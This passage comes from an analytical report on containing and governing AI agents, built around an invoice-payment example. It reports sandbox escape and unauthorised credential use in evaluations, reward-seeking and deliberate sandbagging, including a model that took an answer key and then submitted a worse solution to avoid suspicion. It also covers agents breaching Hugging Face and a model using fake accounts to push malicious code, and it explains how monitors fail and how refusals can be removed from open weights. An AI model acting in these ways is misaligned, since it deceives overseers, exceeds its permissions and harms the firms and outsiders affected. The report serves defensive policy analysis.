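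To find out what governments could do at that later stage, Ansari sorted 20 possible measures into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each as deployable now, two to three years away, five to ten years away, or speculative. Ansari rated 15 of the 20 as deployable now.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because "deployable now" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could depend on the measure. Ansari then tested the measures against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it) at three levels of skill. The good ratings hold if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. No measure was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Retraining a model removes the enforcement built into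 it, but controls on the platform outside the model can survive.

The ratings are also one researcher's judgement of evidence from four vendors. A second person rated seven of the measures, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two, which is decent agreement on a very small sample. The ratings cover only models hosted by commercial providers, so they don't apply to somebody who runs an open-weight model at home. Intermediaries have a much better chance of seeing and stopping an agent whose owner, much like the invoice firm, needs a hosted model and has no special skills than one run by a determined group with its own hardware.

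### Objections to outside gatekeepers

Amazon's case shows why people worry about private gatekeepers. Amazon develops its own shopping assistants, so its wish to exclude a rival's agent may have as much to do with competition as with safety. Model providers, delivery networks and card companies have similar power and, unlike a court, don't usually have to explain a refusal. If each also runs its own identity system, a firm could lose its agent's ID by changing cloud host. Dey and Viradecha describe the big cloud companies' identity systems as proprietary and consider it an open question whether an agent could carry its identity and reputation between platforms.

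Open standards are the usual reply. With Web Bot Auth, any operator can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or anyone else, and a website can accept IDs from several issuers. This removes the technical monopoly, but each site still decides which operators to trust, and a small site will probably copy the list its delivery network recommends. Agentverse lets anyone register an agent without permission. This avoids the gatekeeper but gives up most of the benefit, because a bank learns nothing from the registration about who is responsible for the agent. A right to reasons and an appeal would help a wrongly excluded firm more, but somebody would have to impose that right on gatekeepers.

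Concerns about surveillance are harder to answer. An agent that shops, books doctors and writes letters for someone leaves a detailed record of that person's life, and an ID ties the record to a name. Flanagan (2026) left the IETF's San Francisco meeting asking why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people behind them (*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). Ansari raises a related concern about cloud checks, that monitoring each request intrudes on users far more than monitoring each training run does.

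Chan and colleagues stress that an agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. They compare the link to a car's licence plate, which leads to a driver only through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the ID could reveal only that a real person is responsible. Issuers can also give an agent a different pseudonym for each site, so that a pharmacy and a bookshop can't combine their records. These designs work technically, but their weak point is the intermediary that holds the names. It attracts hackers, and also governments that want to know who sent an agent to read about a protest.

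Some people can't or won't identify themselves. A whistleblower may have good reason to stay anonymous, and a student who builds an agent in a weekend may not have the documents that an issuer requires. But in an agent network without any identities, one person can create many fake participants, for example to swing an online vote. Chan and colleagues call this a Sybil attack.

The best compromise is to match the check to the action. Reading a public page needs no ID, posting a comment might need proof that a person is involved, and moving €48,200 should need a name. Loosemore is stricter in one place, where the first check rejects any unsigned request. Applied to everything, that rule would mostly penalise agents that declare themselves but can't manage the paperwork, while an agent in a customer's browser would pass as the customer. Loosemore also recommends that the service limit the action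 itself, with measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo the result. This handles the browser case better because the limits apply whether or not the service knows that an agent is involved.

Finally, thieves can steal IDs, and many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September to help organisations protect tokens from attackers. Requiring a signature from a private key makes a copied credential useless by itself, and the firm can keep that key outside the agent's sandbox, as it does with the bank password.

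None of this helps when the criminal doesn't need to steal anything. Criminals already pay people to lend their bank accounts, and they could pay them to register agents too. The issuer would then have the name of the person who was paid, not the criminal's. A hijacker can get past these controls even more easily, because the hijacked agent signs with its own key, and the bank will send the money unless the credential or the mandate limits which accounts the agent can pay.

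## Which controls hold if the model is misaligned?

The thieves and hijackers in earlier sections had to trick the model, but a misaligned model can do harm without being tricked. The invoice agent splits €48,200 into five transfers because its training rewarded keeping the queue short, and it may well find another shortcut once the firm has blocked that one.

### Aims and ability

Only training can remove a bad aim, because that requires changing the model's weights. If an agent favours whatever clears its payment queue, a payment cap can block its transfers, but the agent will still have that preference. However, if the model has a bad aim after training, then training has failed. The developer wrongly believed the model was ready, so the developer's assurance that the model will restrain itself is weak evidence that it will.

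A misaligned model may keep some of its trained restraint. An agent that cares too much about keeping its queue short may still refuse to forge a manager's approval, because that part of its training worked. Its restraint is probably weakest where it conflicts with the bad aim. Phoning a supplier to check new bank details slows the queue, so that check is likely to be among the first the agent skips.

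Controls outside the model don't depend on its aims, so a gateway applies the same rules to a request whether the agent is honest or misaligned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for such controls to hold even if someone has planted a hidden flaw in the model's weights.

Outer controls still depend on the model's ability, because sandboxes and gateways are software, and a better model finds more of their flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes an Anthropic test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mozilla uses the model's bug searches to fix its Firefox browser, and an engineer there said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results. The same skill works on the software that confines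 an agent, so a sandbox that is good enough now may not be once models improve, even if its code stays the same.

Better training doesn't necessarily lower the total risk either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have pushed the likelihood down, while the possible damage grows with the model's abilities and access. If *p* is the chance of a serious failure on a given day and *D* is the most it could cost, the expected loss is at most

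*p* × *D*.

Suppose a better model cuts the invoice agent's *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the firm responds by raising the daily payment cap from €50,000 to €500,000. The limit on the expected loss stays at €50 a day, but the most the firm could lose in a day is ten times higher. Anthropic describes a similar change in its own practice. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

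### What models do in a weakened sandbox

A model can become more capable yet less likely to misuse its abilities. Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier Claude models at finding flaws, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it exploits them less. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

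Anthropic's evaluation of this kind, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the design in more detail. Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes, using several kinds of container as well as virtual machines, and tested models in more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions could add pressure, such as a tight deadline, but never told or permitted the model to leave the sandbox. A hardened outer sandbox isolated the tests from real systems, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

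The result depends on what counts as misbehaviour. Siren separates reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic classes only the last as misaligned. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But those newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A firm with a payroll file just outside the sandbox would care about how often agents reach outside, because an agent that reads the file has already seen everyone's salary.

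Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models did better. Its researchers think training examples and practice environments about respecting boundaries may have helped, along with factors they haven't identified. Later models also did better on the British government test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether those models improved because of training or because they noticed the test.

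Models also reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and included an instruction to stop and report if they lacked a permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws and the automated classifier that checks commands in Claude Code. With all three measures, the rate of misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

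That result is good news for a firm with an overeager agent, but it is weaker evidence about a model with a persistent harmful goal. A model that stops when somebody explains the rules was probably cutting corners to finish its task, whereas one pursuing its own goal might read the same rules and carry on. The classifier also sits outside the model, so the combined result doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

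A score of zero does not mean that misaligned use never happens. If a model passes *n* independent scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 1,700 scenarios, that is 0.18%, or roughly one in 570. Anthropic warns that the rates come from artificial tests and aren't the odds of misbehaviour in real use, and that its measures don't replace a properly configured and patched sandbox.

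### How training can create a bad aim

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to do a task well, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's hard to spot because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that learned to do the task well whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

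The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding job that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
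4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

A model that cares only about what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. The more a copy follows the grader instead, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers trained the beliefs into the copies because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

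| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't cause that rate. They did show that its honesty depended on who it thought was rewarding honesty.

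Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their behaviour changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests made it more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes.

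The o3 versions had no safety training, so these results can't show how common reward-seeking is in released models, but they do show that ordinary training for ability can produce it as a side effect. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of reward-seeking in Anthropic's models. In one case, a Claude Mythos model obtained an answer key it wasn't authorised to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

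The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. That may fail here, because the grader sets the reward in those cases too. Suppose the developer adds a thousand invoices with changed bank details and has the grader reward the agent for asking a clerk. An agent that wants to pay only what the firm owes will ask, but so will an agent that does whatever the grader rewards, and both will get the same score. They will act differently later, when working for the firm, if the second agent concludes that nobody is checking or that the firm only counts cleared invoices.

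This also makes the Siren results harder to interpret. Training may have taught Mythos 5.2 to respect boundaries, or that graders reward staying inside them. Either would lower the score, and either would benefit a firm as long as the agent behaves as if a grader were present. An account list at the gateway helps because it applies whether or not the agent thinks it is being graded.

### Capable models or careless containment?

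*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced model safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. People who study the case disagree about whether it shows that capable models defeat containment or that OpenAI had contained the agents badly.

There is a case for blaming the Hugging Face intrusion on the model's capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the agents exploited previously unreported flaws, and patching quickly doesn't help against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*,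 quotes a tester who tried to hold OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber in an ordinary virtual machine. The tester concluded that off-the-shelf virtual machines can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills because they expose too much software to attack.

But OpenAI also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the model's ability. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that an internal team saw suspicious activity in late May and did nothing, and that OpenAI later rebuilt a machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also count several missed chances to notice the problem. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, sees deep flaws in the security practices of the leading AI companies and in how governments regulate them.

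The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests fit the careless reading even better, because the machines were misconfigured and no model had to break out of anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models got into outside systems in four incidents, after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the British test of Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, which they no longer do.

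Neither reading explains everything. The incidents don't show that good containment fails, because none of them tested it. Schneier's tester did show that an ordinary product fails against a strong model, but an ordinary virtual machine has many features that a payment agent doesn't need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends small, purpose-built enforcement code because it gives an attacker less to exploit. But better housekeeping wouldn't have removed the unknown flaws, and the problem continued after the summer. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

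The most plausible explanation is that the agent was capable enough to make some kind of breach likely, and that carelessness made the July incident longer and worse. A weaker agent might have run for months without finding the same unpatched flaw. As models improve, the same carelessness is more likely to lead to a breach.

Neither reading addresses why the agents tried at all, either. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, but later saw it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a contractor from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That looks a lot like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.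 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent has less reason to break the rules if it has an acceptable way to give up, which may be part of why Siren's instruction to stop and report worked so well. The invoice firm can easily do the same by letting the agent send any invoice to a clerk without losing credit for it.

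The incidents are limited evidence about ordinary products because, as NVIDIA notes, all of the summer's reported cases involved reduced safeguards. NVIDIA advises matching isolation to the model, with the tightest restrictions and automatic quarantine for any model that runs without guardrails. Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do, but the sandbox alone then has to contain the model.

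### Containment without detection

After the summer's incidents, AI companies moved quickly to tighten their sandboxes. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, Institute for Security and Technology, December 2026) argues that tighter sandboxes are not enough, because people can't contain or control what they can't see, and the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what models can do.

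AI companies have been slow to notice or act on incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign in May but took no effective action until July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that another company's AI was responsible. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, in which its model had entered someone else's systems. Anthropic had full access to the records and good reason to look, but that incident came to light only in August, seven months later, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A later scan of some 481 million transcripts found no more of similar severity.

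The second half is too strong if it means that containment always needs an observer. A gateway that refuses unknown accounts will refuse them at three in the morning with nobody watching. Detection matters for what the rules don't cover, which means routes that nobody thought to block and harmful actions that the rules allow. For the second of these, containment and detection limit the loss together. If the gateway lets the agent pay out at most *c* a day, and the firm takes *t* days to notice that something is wrong, the agent can misdirect at most

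*c* × *t*.

With a daily cap of €50,000, a firm could lose up to €1.5 million if it reviews payments once a month, or €50,000 if it reviews them every day. The cap doesn't limit money sent by a route that bypasses the gateway, so the firm can rely only on detection for those losses.

Detection needs evidence that the agent can't edit, which rules out its own report and any log in a folder it can write to. NVIDIA recommends permanent records kept outside the agent's reach. The invoice firm's bank statement is already such a record. A clerk can compare it with the gateway's log each morning. Any payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the gateway, and the clerk can freeze the account without knowing how.

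### What each layer covers

Misbehaviour that breaks no rule is the hardest kind for outer layers to stop. In a response to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, compares a misaligned agent to a corrupt employee. The agent has legitimate access and can gather data, credentials and influence "through individually permitted actions". Unlike an employee, it has no colleagues who might notice a change in its manner.

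In the British test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum. A gateway that allowed access to the site involved would probably have let this through, because opening accounts and posting messages are everyday actions there.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent is paying a padded invoice. Suppose a regular supplier bills for 1,200 boxes but the warehouse received only 1,000. Querying the difference would take a week, so the agent records the invoice as matched and pays it. The supplier's account is on file and the amount is under the cap. The table compares this with three other things a misaligned agent might do.

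| What the agent does | Training | Coded rules, sandbox and gateway | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a payment to avoid waiting for approval | Can remove the motive | A cap on the daily total stops it | Finds splits spread over several days |
| Looks for a way out of its sandbox | Makes attempts rarer | Hold until the agent finds a flaw | Shortens the breach |
| Pays a padded invoice from an approved supplier | Can prevent it | Let it through | Finds it if someone counts the boxes |
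| Behaves well only when it expects a grader | May fail to remove it, or may have caused it | Apply the same limits at all times | Works if the agent can't tell when anyone is looking |

Controls in the orchestration code and the network work best against actions that someone can describe in advance, such as paying an unknown account. They get weaker as the model gets better at finding flaws in them. Training can prevent harmful actions that no rule describes, but only if it gave the model the right goals, and good behaviour in tests is limited evidence that it did.

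A firm can catch some failures that its rules would otherwise miss by giving the rules better data. If the warehouse records each delivery in a system that the agent can't change, the gateway can compare the invoice with the delivery record and refuse to pay for 200 missing boxes. This works against any misaligned agent, however capable, that can't break into the warehouse system or the gateway. It wouldn't catch an agent that always orders from the more expensive of two honest suppliers, because every delivery would match its invoice.

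## Which controls hold if the deployer misuses the agent?

Checking invoices against the warehouse's records works because the firm wants to know how many boxes arrived. A deployer committing fraud would delete that check, leaving only the controls that someone else runs. How many of those exist depends mainly on who runs the model.

### Three ways to run the same agent

Suppose a thief wants an agent to pose as a packaging company and tell its customers that its bank details have changed. The thief could sign up for a provider's own agent product, where the provider supplies the model, the framework and often the machine the agent works on. A thief with some programming skill could instead write a framework and pay for access to a hosted model, so that the provider handles only the prompts and replies. Or the thief could download an open-weight model and run everything on machines they own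 or rent.

The table shows whether the thief could switch off each control.

| Control | Provider's own agent product | Hosted model in the deployer's framework | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | No | No | Yes, by altering the weights |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge from filtered training data | No | No | Partly, because more training can fill them |
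| Provider's filters, monitoring and account bans | No | No | There is no provider |
| Permission rules and approval requests | Only where the product has a setting for it | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox and gateway | No if the provider hosts them, yes if they run on the deployer's computer | Yes | Yes |
| Checks by the victims' banks, email services and other outsiders | No | No | No |

A deployer who writes their own framework gets rid of the permission rules and the sandbox. Running an open-weight model also removes the provider, which is usually the only outsider that can read the agent's instructions.

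Deployers can use one provider's framework with another provider's model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI measured the performance of its own open-weight model mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Some deployers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which could choose to monitor prompts as a closed provider does.

### Lying to a hosted model

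A deployer can't retrain a hosted model to stop refusing, but does control nearly everything the model reads. A malicious deployer can lie in the system prompt, which ranks highest in the instruction hierarchy, and can build tools that return false results.

Some prohibitions trained into a model are meant to hold whatever the system prompt contains, but the model has to recognise that a request falls under one. Claude models broke into outside systems this year after testers wrongly told them they were in a simulation, and a dishonest deployer could make the same false claim deliberately. Coding agents already accept some undisguised malicious requests, and they would probably accept more if given a plausible excuse.

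The provider has a second chance to catch misuse because it can review the account's whole history. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that this is easier than building safety into the model, which has to judge each request as it arrives. An analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine, and sometimes a real attack as evidence of what they were for. The risk of losing the account or being prosecuted may also deter some people.

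The review often comes too late for the first victims. If the agent has already written to 400 customers, closing the account protects only customers the agent hasn't yet contacted.

### What have providers caught?

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have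 attracted little attention.

In those campaigns ChatGPT mostly helped people write. In autumn 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case in which an agent carried out most of a cyber espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of this kind conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen, a consultancy that urges the US to invest faster in AI for cyber defence and attack, also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

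These reports prove that such misuse happens and that providers catch some of it. They can't show how much they miss. If a provider catches *c* operations and its monitoring detects a share *d* of them, the true number is

*c* / *d*.

Twenty bans could mean 25 operations in total if monitoring catches 80% of them, or 400 if it catches 5%. Nobody outside the company knows what share it catches, and the company may not know either. Anthropic searched its own complete records for break-ins by its models and still missed one.

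The reports are also poor evidence that a ban ended an operation, because a banned operator can open an account elsewhere. The company also chooses which cases to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked, and a selection of successful cases is still not enough to judge it.

Providers can report misuse only of models they host. If OpenAI and Anthropic caught fewer hackers next year, the hackers might have given up, or they might have moved to open-weight models that nobody monitors.

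### What survives in open weights?

Trained refusals are a weak control against a deployer who misuses the agent. The counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that compared the major closed and open-weight models. The results were generally poor, and open-weight models altered to stop refusing had almost no guardrails left.

Some models have few effective safeguards for a hacker to remove. British and US government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights became public. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and that it helped with both without refusing.

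A developer can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering with knowledge relevant to biological threats, training models on filtered data and then trying to restore the missing knowledge with further training. It reports that the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens (pieces of text), and that they resisted better than the alternatives in every attack but one.

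Filtering also held up when the extra training was harmless. After further training on encyclopedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the biological test stayed the same, but two other safeguards, which the researchers had added after the main training, grew weaker. This matters to honest firms too, because retraining a model on their own invoices could damage refusals they want to keep. Combining those safeguards with filtering gave stronger protection than either alone.

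Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research but may not be much for an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering is also less useful for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent with a browser can look up facts that its model never learned. Filtering still hinders the deployer somewhat, because a model without background knowledge is more likely to misunderstand what it finds.

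### Moonshot's experiment

Moonshot has tried filtering on a model close to the best available. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

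According to Maier, the company measured the effect by testing the agent on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each task, the agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
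| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

These figures are Moonshot's own, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports those for K3 and DeepSeek. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The effect of filtering looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but a hacker who can choose among many targets would hardly notice the difference.

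The effect was probably small because exploiting a flaw consists mostly of reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted its model to do well. Facts about dangerous viruses are fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology. The removal also came too late to affect what K3 had already learned, since Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training. The *Deep Ignorance* models never saw the filtered material in their main training.

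Moonshot defends the release by saying that open models shouldn't be better at hacking than existing models, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. When Maier wrote in October, nobody outside the company could test the comparison with closed models.

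AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since published an independent test using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the result supports Moonshot's claim about its relative position. It also means anyone with the hardware can now run a model that hacks about as well as the best closed models did in June.

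One developer's restraint also matters less when a rival doesn't match it. A deployer who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download DeepSeek's model, which did better on Moonshot's own test.

### Training that resists alteration

Some researchers try to train refusals that are hard to remove. Nobody yet knows how well this works, because studies have used different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common test to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, using nine kinds of tampering. Developers can use a shared test to compare defences before release, but it covers only the attacks its designers thought to include.

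*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release. For other models, firms and governments have little reason to believe that the safeguards will last once the weights are public. Developers can't fix weak safeguards after release either, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

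### How far behind are open-weight models?

With safeguards this weak, a deployer who uses open weights is limited mainly by the models being somewhat less capable than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

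The gap between open and closed models has not steadily narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this year. The gap is a little wider for long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, so at any moment the best closed agents can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open agents can.

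Open-weight models lag by a similar or larger margin in hacking. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and says it has stayed about the same since. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest systems inside the labs.

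Hardware limits some deployers too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory, far more than a laptop has, so most thieves would have to rent the equipment from a cloud host. Ansari cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make control through computing providers partly obsolete, because running them doesn't depend on a few cloud companies. That seems overstated for the largest models today. It is more convincing for smaller ones, and developers keep fitting more ability into models that run on ordinary computers.

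The lag gives banks and software makers some time to see what a closed model makes possible and prepare before people can run something similar without a provider's controls. But a few months may not be enough if the defence is slow. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

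### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their central example is the phishing email, whose text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

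The thief's letter to the packaging company's customers works the same way. An honest business that changed banks would send a nearly identical letter. The thief doesn't need to defeat the model's training, because the request contains nothing the model was trained to refuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of harmful websites. They also propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. They make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they still see some use in safety training. They admit that outside defences place a large burden on everybody else.

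Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. O'Keefe meant that some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so each problem needs its own judgement rather than a blanket rule against either kind. The two positions are closer than the essays' titles suggest, and differ mostly over how often a model has enough information to recognise misuse.

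Agents have changed that in O'Keefe's favour. In 2024 a chatbot might see only the letter. An agent that runs the whole fraud has to collect the customers' addresses, copy the company's letterhead and send the letters from an account the company doesn't own. Together, those steps look much more like fraud than the letter alone does. The thief can divide the work among several agents, but that takes more effort and makes mistakes more likely.

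Hacking also fits O'Keefe's view better than it used to. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for flaws. The results from Lee and AISI make that hard to maintain for today's models, and Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves asked for each kind of misuse to be judged on current evidence. Lambert (2026), who researches open models, reconsidered the question that October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. Lambert describes the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. That doesn't show that open models caused it, but where outside defences are slow, even a modest limit in the model gives people more time to install an update.

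The argument still holds for misuse that consists of ordinary business. If the firm's owner uses the agent to pay a shell company for office cleaning that never happened, each step looks legitimate to the model. Better training would not reveal the fraud, but a tax inspector could find out by asking to see the offices.

The argument is also stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer's only lasting control over an open-weight model is in the weights, although the deployer can alter them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that if defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. They recognised that closed providers can monitor queries. That advantage has become more important with agents, because a provider can follow a whole operation and stop it partway.

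The remaining controls are with the people and systems the agent deals with. If a customer's bank checks the payee's name against the account, or a clerk phones the packaging company on a number already on file, the forged letter fails regardless of which model wrote it.

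## What can governments and standards bodies require at each layer?

EU law requires banks to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers. That duty works well as law because it falls on companies that supervisors already know and can fine, and because anyone can see whether a bank offers the check. Duties concerning AI agents are rarely as easy to assign and enforce. Before imposing one, a lawmaker needs to know who must comply, how many of them there are, whether the law can reach them, and whether the duty is precise enough for a court to tell when someone has broken it.

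Rules at the model layer would apply to few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed US scheme for testing models before release, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could test their models faster than a new industry of private assessors could. The labs' duty is harder to define. A law can require a lab to test its model and report the results, but nobody can specify in advance how the model should treat every unusual invoice.

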